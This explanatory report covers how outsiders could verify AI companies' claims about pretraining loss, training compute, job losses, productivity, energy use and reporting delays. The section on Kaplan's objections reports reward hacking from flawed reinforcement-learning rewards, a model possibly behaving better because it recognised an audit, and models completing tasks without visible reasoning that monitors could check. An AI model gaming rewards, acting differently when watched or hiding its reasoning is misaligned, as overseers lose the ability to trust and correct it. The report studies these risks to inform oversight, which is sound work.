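Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the shapes of the companies' loss curves, because each company uses its own test data and its own units. Anthropic's losses of around 0.24 and OpenAI's of around 0.75 therefore do not show that Anthropic's models predict text better.

Part of the difference comes from how companies split text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. A company that splits the passage into 150 tokens reports a loss of 0.80 per token, while one that splits it into 200 reports 0.60. A common limit of 0.70 would stop the first company but not the second, although their models are equally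 good.

A simple solution to this problem is to divide by the length of the text in bytes (units of computer storage) instead of the number of tokens. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, a post by the AI company Magic, uses this method to compare Magic's models with others on the same unseen mathematics problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 0.678 bits per byte and Kimi K2 0.695. Magic could test these two because their developers have released the weights.

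For a closed model, an outside evaluator would need access to the version produced by pretraining, which companies do not usually offer to customers. The evaluator could then measure the model's loss on a passage that no developer had seen. The test would take little computing power and reveal little beyond the loss itself. If several companies agreed to it, their losses would be comparable and verified.

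### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's capability scores together illustrate this problem.

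| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, while their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

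The second drawback he gives is that a developer can make its loss look worse with almost no downside. According to 机器之心, Kaplan gives the example of changing the final part of pretraining, which can raise the loss without weakening the finished model. Customers never see the loss, so they would not object. To lower its capability score, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and an auditor could more easily discover the lie. Davidmanheim partly disagrees. He thinks loss is harder to distort than most other plausible measures, but accepts that a company could easily distort it on purpose.

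Thirdly, Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can train a model to pursue the reward itself. As evidence, he cites an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better. Four models given the same later training scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from smallest to largest.

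Four models from one company are weak evidence for this, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. The largest, Fable 5.2, was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the audit. OpenAI, by contrast, is worried by its finding that models with lower loss can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

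Only the first of these objections matters much if governments want to follow progress without limiting it. A company that faces no limit has little reason to raise its reported loss or to move work out of pretraining. Companies would still need to report loss alongside a measure of the finished model. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI research is done by AI. He would have embedded evaluators check them.

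### The claim about 10^26 operations

According to Kaplan's article and posts by his colleague Sam McCandlish, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, notes that McCandlish said the total includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates were typically too high. The claim also matters legally because SB 53 starts to apply above 10^26 operations.

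One of those estimates came from Vladimir Nesov, who writes regularly on the subject and had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. In the same discussion, he now concludes that some Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, fell below 10^26. To make his calculations fit, he has revised his assumptions about the models' size, the number format used to train them and how efficiently Anthropic's chips run.

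Outsiders have to estimate the computing power used in training from what they can observe. Epoch AI estimated from Claude 3 Opus's test scores that its training took 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and labelled the estimate as low-precision. This method will overestimate if a developer finds more efficient ways to train, because the same score then takes less computing power. Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. If other developers have become as efficient as Anthropic says it has, the real number may be lower.

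Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so it may not apply to the largest. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos took about 10^27 operations to train, a guess based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power. Kaplan's statement is compatible with that guess. Nesov also thinks the Mythos and Fable models may exceed 10^26 operations.

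Anthropic has therefore corrected the public record, but the only evidence for the correction is its own statement. Its engineers certainly know the true figures, so an honest mistake is unlikely. The company also benefits from the claim, which makes it look efficient and supports its campaign for laws to cover models trained with less computing power. That is no reason to disbelieve the claim, but an assessor who cites it should attribute it to Anthropic and should not apply it to any particular model.

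An auditor could check the claim without learning much about how Anthropic designs its models. An H100, a common Nvidia chip, performs at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in ordinary training. If the records showed that a model had used 10 million chip-hours, the most it could have taken is:

10,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^15 = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

The auditor could then confirm that training the model took fewer than 10^26 operations without knowing the model's size or its training data. The main difficulty is making sure that the 10 million hours include everything. A developer might leave out an earlier run that the model built on, or the computing used by another model to generate some of its training data. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that unclear rules about what to count create loopholes in laws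 that depend on thresholds, and they propose seven principles for consistent accounting.

### From company logs to shared data centres

The Scientific Advisory Board of the UN (2025) lists the kinds of claims about AI that verification could cover, including training runs, safety tests, evaluation results, the uses of a model and the size of computing resources. The methods below mostly concern training runs and computing resources, and are listed from least to most intrusive.

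| Method | What it could prove | What it could not prove | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited logs | How the company recorded its use of computing power | That the log is complete and the labels are right | Possible with existing equipment |
| Notices that a cloud provider confirms | How much computing power a customer used, and broadly whether for training or for running models | What happened in other data centres | Providers already have most of the information |
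| Meters on power and network traffic | How busy a known site is, and whether its activity fits the declared work | What a model can do, or what happens at unknown sites | Basic power meters exist; detailed traffic checks are still at the design stage |
| Attestation built into chips, which sign a record of what they run | That a particular chip ran a particular program | What other chips did, or that nobody tampered with the chip | Needs more development before rival states could rely on it |
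| Jointly run data centres | That declared work gives the declared result when both sides watch it run again | That no undeclared work exists | Some years away |

An audited log adds little if the company can edit it beforehand, so the second method is a useful check on the first. If a developer's log shows 10 million chip-hours and its cloud provider billed it for 15 million, the auditor knows something is missing from the log. The check is weaker when the provider has invested in the developer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, and of little use when the developer owns the data centre. Outside estimates can help a little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five of the leading developers use, so a developer that declared a total far below its estimate would at least need to explain the difference.

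*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system for rival states and existing data centres. Devices on the network cables capture evidence of what the machines are doing. The company commits to its records in advance, for example by handing over a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if it changed them. Inspectors then choose records at random and check them on computers with no outside connection, partly by repeating the calculations. Since the company cannot predict which records they will choose, they need to check only a few. The system could distinguish training from ordinary use and show whether only approved models were running. The overview is still a working paper, and it describes its plan for examining the evidence as tentative.

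Harack and colleagues think a scheme that includes jointly run data centres would take about five years of serious effort. They find that states could verify some other agreements with existing hardware.

All five methods are less effective when inspectors do not know about a site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as giving one party greater confidence in another, typically by detecting violations. This is a more modest aim than proving that there are no violations. Evasion is possible under every method in the table, but harder when inspectors combine several.

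Anthropic's disclosure suggests that hidden projects could also be smaller than many people had assumed. If an H100 achieves about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 32,000 chips for 90 days. A run of 10^25 operations takes 3,200 chips in the same time and would be much easier to conceal. backslashN calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on checking computing power. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities require. He roughly estimates that training a model as capable as Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations, even with the latest improvements.

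This is a serious problem for a treaty that bans large training runs, but a smaller one for a scientific panel, which mainly wants to know what a few well-known companies are doing at sites that are hard to hide. Audited logs and confirmation from cloud providers would answer many of the panel's questions about computing power without new hardware.

### Dean and Larsen's accounts of computing power

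The most detailed plan for such logs is Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which came out on 17 November. They want companies to slow AI development by moving computing power away from research that makes models more capable. Outsiders would have to see that the move had really happened, so the plan includes a system of accounts with four steps:

1. The company logs all its computing work in chip-hours. Each entry records details such as the type of chip, the user, the model and the data, depending on the kind of work.
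2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, sorts the work into categories with a mixture of AI and human judgement, and estimates how much capacity was idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one example of a company that is not slowing down, capabilities research uses 64% of computing power. Serving customers uses 19%, and another 2% goes to customer work that the company later uses for training. Filters against misuse use 4%, other research uses 4%, and 7% is idle. After a slowdown, capabilities research would use 20% and serving customers 51%.

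Step 2 involves the hardest judgements. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic took a similar approach in September, when it left such mixed work out of its safety share. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err towards counting work as capabilities work. They accept a more complicated definition that experts can still apply consistently, because the simplest rule, counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, would prevent the company from using its remaining computing power for safety research.

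To expose mislabelled work, the company would publish descriptions of, for example, 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If 10% of the computing power reported outside that category is really used for capabilities research, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears among the 30 is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance is 45% in one report and 91% over four. Readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

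Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the accounts somewhere that false statements have consequences. They would start with the safety framework that SB 53 requires and move to financial reports or direct regulation as soon as possible. They expect this to make companies check their own figures more carefully, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they were not lying.

They do not think the basic version is strong enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would then have much more to gain from cheating. With additional safeguards, they argue, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had a significant incentive to cheat. The figure is a projection and does not come from a trial inside a company.

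An error of that size would matter more after a slowdown than before it. If the 6% is a share of all the company's computing power, a company that reports using 66% for capabilities might be using 72%, which is 9% more than it reports. A company that reports 20% might be using 26%, which is 30% more. A regulator that wanted to be confident that the true share was below 20% would have to set the reported limit at 14%.

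## What companies report about effects on jobs, productivity and energy

Accounts of computing power would help outsiders follow how companies develop AI. Reports on AI's effects have to come from many more companies, including employers that cut staff and firms that run data centres, but they are easier to check because researchers can compare them with payroll records, experiments and electricity data.

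### Layoff notices in New York

Large employers in New York must notify the state at least 90 days before a mass layoff, under rules known as WARN (Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification). In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to collect more information through these notices, according to the National Law Review. Since March 2025, employers have had to state whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Those that say it did must specify whether the technology was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*.

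After almost a year, no employer had named AI. GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counted more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. The employers that left the box blank included Amazon, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) reported in December that still no notice had named AI in the year after the change, but gave no new total.

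Companies' public statements give a very different picture. Goldman Sachs, whose own notice did not mention automation, counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that only about 1,200 of them came in October. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tracks announced job cuts, found 142,393 cuts attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694, or a little under 5%, in the same months of 2025. The two counts probably overlap, so adding them together would count some layoffs twice.

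Employers did not blame AI for any of the job cuts in their notices to New York State. Had they blamed it for 5% of them, the total would have been roughly 1,400 jobs. The comparison is rough, since a few large companies in other states may account for many of the announced cuts, but it suggests that whether employers blame AI depends partly on who is asking.

### Why a company might give two answers

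Companies have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts when they talk to investors, because citing AI makes them sound efficient, while blaming weak sales makes them sound as if they are in trouble. They gain nothing by ticking the box for AI on a layoff notice, which goes to the state and may reach unions and journalists.

Fortune (2024) reported that Carol Tomé, chief executive of the parcel company UPS, credited new technologies, including AI, with helping to make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. But a spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers.

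A company may honestly leave the automation box blank, because it is unclear whether automation "contributed" to layoffs made to pay for computer chips, or made because the company expects AI to do the work next year. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

The cause of layoffs would be even harder to report in a recession. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by Goldman's Joseph Briggs, who found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A manager who cuts 200 jobs in a recession may sincerely blame the economy, even if AI is the only reason the company could spare those workers. Layoff notices might therefore be least informative about the cause when AI is displacing the most workers.

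Neither count measures how many jobs AI has eliminated. That would require estimating how many people each company would have employed without AI. Both counts also miss employers that stop hiring, because they have no layoffs to report. Payroll data can show a drop in hiring, so the studies of young workers cited by the UN's scientific panel are better evidence on this point, even though their findings conflict.

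The 208,000 layoffs Goldman counted average about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers laid off or discharged about 1.7 million people in a typical month of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the 208,000 with 319,000 construction jobs in building data centres. Subtracting one figure from the other would be of little use to a government, because the layoff figure records what companies said, while the construction figure is an economic estimate about different workers.

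### What new laws would ask employers

Several states have decided to require more information from employers. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to state in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. California's SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September, also amends the state's law on layoff notices. According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, it covers layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automated technology. The employer must describe which job functions it will automate, and the state must publish a quarterly summary.

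A description of job functions is more useful than a ticked box, because former employees can dispute it. But an employer can avoid giving one by deciding that AI's role was not "substantial". Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law leaves the existing penalties unchanged, and the civil penalty for failing to give proper notice is at most $500 a day.

New York's legislature passed a broader bill in 2026, the AI Labor Information Act, which was waiting for Hochul's signature in late August. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report each year the number of workers displaced by AI, the hours cut and added, the jobs created, and the positions left unfilled because of AI. The last item would cover hires that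 were never made, which layoff notices cannot show.

In Congress, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, under which companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. The department would then compile a public report. Three House members introduced a version in June 2026. According to Giella, one of them, Sara Jacobs, also expects data on hiring and retraining.

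All these laws and bills rely on the employer's opinion about cause. A state could instead ask for facts, such as the number of staff and vacancies in each occupation and the date the company introduced an AI system. Officials could check the staff numbers against the payroll records employers already file for unemployment insurance, and economists could then estimate AI's effect by comparing similar firms.

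### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Claims about productivity can be wrong even when nobody has a reason to mislead. The clearest evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein, 2025).

METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, along with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

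| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers believed afterwards that they had needed about 80 minutes with it, but they had needed about 119. Economists and machine learning experts whom METR consulted had predicted that AI would save nearly 40% of the time.

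The 19% slowdown was measured in only 16 programmers, working on code they knew extremely well, where AI had less to offer. The statistical uncertainty was large, and the models are now far out of date. The programmers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is more relevant to company reports. In a survey, they would have honestly reported a gain, and an auditor would have found their answers correctly recorded. Anthropic's engineers, who estimated in a survey that Claude made them about 50% more productive, could be making the same error, though they might also be right.

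METR's later results, by contrast, suggest that AI saves programmers time. METR began a second study in August 2025 and published early figures in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI than without it, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR regards these numbers as unreliable because programmers' reluctance to work without AI distorted the experiment. Some refused to join if they might have to work without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do unaided. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger than the study could measure. METR decided to redesign the experiment. Outsiders may find it increasingly difficult to check companies' productivity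 claims with such trials, which need people who are willing to work without AI.

Comparisons between workers who choose to use AI and those who don't are easier to make but harder to interpret. Wilkins cites the workplace analytics firm ActivTrak, which found that AI users worked 90 minutes longer a day than non-users. This might be because AI creates extra work, or because people with more work to do are quicker to adopt it.

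### What usage data can show

Anthropic and OpenAI also have evidence from people's conversations with their models. Both companies publish studies of these conversations, and nobody else could produce these studies.

The Anthropic Economic Index began in February 2025 with about a million conversations. Claude sorted them by the tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation involves. Computing and mathematical work accounted for 37%. A later edition found that the share of conversations in which users handed Claude a whole task with little back-and-forth had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months.

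OpenAI worked with outside economists on its counterpart, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations, so no person had to read them. By mid-2025 more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. The sample left out business accounts, so it provides little evidence of how companies use ChatGPT.

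Usage data from AI companies can show early on which tasks people bring to AI and how the mix is changing. A statistical agency might take a year or more to learn the same from a survey. But each company sees only its own customers, who may differ from those of other companies. Claude is popular with programmers, for example, so a high share of computing tasks in its usage data partly reflects who chooses Claude.

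The larger difficulty is that a conversation's economic effects come after it ends. When an employee asks a chatbot to write ten product descriptions, the employer may have dismissed a copywriter, or may be publishing descriptions it would never have paid someone to write, or the employee may spend the afternoon correcting errors. The record of the conversation would look the same in each case.

In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken people without AI. Claude estimated that they would have taken about 90 minutes on average, and that AI cut the time by 80%. Anthropic calculated that if the whole American economy adopted current models over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. In January 2026, Anthropic reduced this figure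 to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points to account for tasks at which Claude fails.

Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates against software tasks of known length and found them nearly as accurate as programmers' own. This supports the estimate of how long the work takes without AI, but not the 80% time saving, because Anthropic could not see how long users spent checking and repairing the results after they closed the chat. The programmers in METR's trial misjudged their total time with AI, which included this kind of checking and repair.

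Companies could make usage data much more informative by letting researchers link it to employment records. Chatterji and colleagues did this on a small scale, in a secure system that returned only totals for groups of users. A national statistics office could link usage data to tax and payroll records, and compare wages and hiring at firms that adopted AI early with those at similar firms that did not.

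### Energy and water per query

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Mistral and Google each published figures on the resources their models use. Sam Altman gave OpenAI's figures in a personal blog post in June. Mistral published its figures in July, from a study with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency, ADEME. Google published its figures in August with a technical paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

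| | OpenAI | Mistral | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | An "average" ChatGPT query | A 400-token answer from Mistral Large 2 | The median text prompt in the Gemini apps |
| Electricity | 0.34 watt-hours | Not published | 0.24 watt-hours |
| Greenhouse gases (CO₂ equivalent) | Not published | 1.14 grams | 0.03 grams |
| Water | About 0.3 millilitres | 45 millilitres | 0.26 millilitres |
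| Training | Not mentioned | In a separate total for the model | Left out |
| Method | None given | Summary | Detailed paper |

Mistral's figure for water is more than 170 times Google's. Much of the gap comes from what each company counted. Google included only the water that cools its data centres, while Mistral used life-cycle accounting, which also covers water used elsewhere, for example in generating electricity. Mistral's model may well be less efficient too, and its 400-token answer may be longer than a typical Gemini one.

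Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that generating electricity for American data centres consumes about 4.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, generating the 0.24 watt-hours used by a Gemini prompt would add roughly 1.1 millilitres to the water figure Google published, making the total about five times as large.

Google's carbon figure is similarly incomplete because it is reduced to account for the clean electricity that Google buys under contract. On a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the same prompt would cause about 0.1 grams of emissions, three times the published figure.

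Google's electricity figure is the best documented of the three. Elsworth and colleagues counted idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling as well as the AI chips, and point out that a narrower method would have given only 0.10 watt-hours. But the figure is a median, which can be far below the average when a few prompts use much more electricity than the rest. If nine prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and a tenth uses 10, the median is 0.2 and the average is 1.18. Google did not publish the average or the number of prompts, so outsiders cannot calculate a total. The figure also excludes images and video.

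Independent researchers have supported parts of these figures but could not verify them. Four months before Altman gave his number, Epoch AI estimated that a typical ChatGPT query used 0.3 watt-hours, based on the likely size of the model and the chips it ran on. It also estimated that a query with a very long document attached could use about 40 watt-hours. For GPT-5, researchers at the University of Rhode Island estimated an average of about 18 watt-hours per medium-length answer, more than 50 times Altman's figure. They inferred this from response times and guesses about hardware, so it may be far too high, but OpenAI has not published the data needed to check it.

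Outsiders can measure the energy use of models whose weights are public. In May 2025, researchers working with *MIT Technology Review* found that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, used about 1.9 watt-hours per answer, while another open model used more than 900 watt-hours to generate five seconds of video. A per-query figure for text is therefore a poor guide to the energy use of a company that also sells video.

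Altman's figure may not cover most of a chatbot company's energy use. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, those prompts would use 850 megawatt-hours a day, or a constant 35 megawatts. OpenAI later put its computing capacity for 2025 at about 1,900 megawatts. It may not have used all of that capacity, which grew quickly during the year, but Altman's figure appears to account for only a few percent of it. Training, research, business customers and heavier requests presumably take most of the rest.

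Efficiency gains can also distract from growth in total energy use. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, while its data centres' electricity use rose by 27% in 2024. Both figures can be accurate, since Google also served more users and trained larger models.

### Compulsory reports from European data centres

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centre operators to report each year on any site with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. They must give the whole site's electricity and water use, its share of renewable energy and how much waste heat it reuses. The first reports were due in September 2024.

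The Commission's first technical assessment, published in 2025, found that only about 36% of the data centres it believed the rules covered had reported. Some national governments had been late in setting up their systems, and some operators may not have known that they had to report. But the low rate also shows that a legal duty achieves little at first without enforcement. Each member state decides on its own penalties. Averages based on the sites that did report are unreliable, because efficient operators have more reason to report.

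The rules keep figures for individual sites confidential, so the public sees only totals for countries and the EU as a whole. The reports also don't separate AI from other computing, so electricity used to train a model and to store company email in the same data centre appears as one figure.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how much energy a model used, or estimate it from the computing power used, and to give the AI Office this information on request. The form that accompanies the code of practice covers the energy for training but not the electricity needed to run the model for customers, which may be much greater for a popular model.

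The UN's panel is therefore right that no standard measurement covers an AI system's whole life. Google's figure excludes training, the EU's form covers nothing after training, and the data-centre reports do not identify the model. Mistral came closest to covering everything, reporting a total of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training Mistral Large 2 and running it for 18 months, but it did not report electricity use, which would have been the easiest figure to compare.

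A more useful report would give a company's total electricity use for the year, divided between training, research and serving customers, along with the number of queries and the average electricity used per query of each type. An auditor could check the total against bills from power companies and cloud providers. Auditors have no equivalent check on a company's reasons for layoffs, which its managers may never have written down.

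## How far reports lag behind development

Even an accurate, verified report can mislead a government if the company has already replaced the models it describes. The reporting delay includes the wait until the report is due and the time before its intended reader can see it, while the company writes it or scientists work it into an assessment. The questions and legal thresholds can also be out of date, even if the company reports on time every quarter, because someone has to notice that they no longer fit and then change them.

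### How quickly a report ages

The cost of a delay depends on how fast the subject changes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Length here means the time a human expert would need. If an ability doubles every d months, then over m months it grows by this factor:

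growth = 2^(m/d)

Suppose a yearly report comes out three months after data collection ends. Its figures are 15 months old just before the next report appears. In that time, an ability that doubles every seven months grows to 4.4 times its reported level, and one that doubles every four months grows to 13 times.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates in November. The doubling time is now even shorter, at about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

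| Report | Greatest age | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | 4 months | 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, published after three months | 15 months | 4.4 times | 13 times | 18 times |
| Quarterly, published after one month | 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.2 times |
| Notice of an event within 15 days | Half a month | 1.05 times | 1.09 times | 1.10 times |

More frequent reports help more than faster publication. Even if the yearly report were published instantly, its figures would be 12 months old by the time the next one appeared, and an ability that doubles every four months would have grown eightfold. With a quarterly report that took three months to publish, the figures would be at most six months old, and the same ability would have grown by a factor of 2.8.

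Reporting delays matter less for things that change more slowly. Google's data centres, for example, used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. At that rate, a 15-month-old figure would understate current use by about a quarter, which is tolerable for many purposes.

### Why the trend may not hold

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that the seven-month figure comes from METR's original data for 2019 to 2025. Progress has since sped up. A forum post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, so the pace can change considerably between yearly reports.

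The measurements are also becoming less certain as the tasks get longer. In January METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The calculations above need only the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

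A more serious doubt is whether success on neatly specified software tasks carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. In Epoch AI's own trial, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

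If ability at real work doubled only once a year, a 15-month-old report would understate it by a factor of 2.4. That error is much smaller than a factor of 13, but still too large for a government assessing what AI can do. Naam's correction also depends on self-reports, since only OpenAI and Google could say how their staff used AI.

### The UN's July report, five months later

The benchmark chart in the Panel's July 2026 report runs to the spring, so its newest scores were only about two months old when the report was published. The report predicted that if the trend continued, AI agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. By November, according to Faisal, the best models could finish tasks about a working week long.

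The report's description of what AI still did badly is more out of date. The Panel listed "executing complex or multi-step projects" among the remaining limitations. Britain's AISI tests something close to this by having models attack simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that, in every completed run, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network with no deliberately planted way in.

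The two networks are too different for results across them to show a rate of progress, so comparing models on the harder one is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face, failed every time on that network, while its successors always succeeded. Someone relying on the July report in December would not have known about this change.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three important limits of AISI's result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The test shows that models are rapidly getting better at attacking, but it cannot show how they would fare against a company with an alert security team.

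Outside testers also face delays. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building AISI's network. If model capabilities doubled every four months, they would grow 2.4-fold in that time. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) says AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it skips some. In May, its list of recent models it had not measured included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

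A yearly report may even describe an ability as exclusive when anyone can already download a model that has it. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on hacking tasks and about seven months on the April network. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

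### What happens when training takes less computing power

Legal thresholds can become outdated even faster than reports. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer. The consequences depend on whether each of the law's duties applies to the company or to the model.

Under California's 2025 definitions, a company is a frontier developer if it "has trained", or has begun to train, a model using more computing operations than a set threshold. The definition has no time limit, so one model above the threshold is enough, even if it is old. But most of the duties concern the company's frontier models, which don't include models trained with fewer operations.

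| Duty under SB 53 | Newest model is above 10^26 | Newest model is below, but an older one is above | No model has ever been above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes, but it need cover only the older model | No |
| Publish a report on the newest model at release | Yes | No | No |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Yes | For the older model only | No |
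| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | For the older model only | No |
| Respect SB 53's whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | No |

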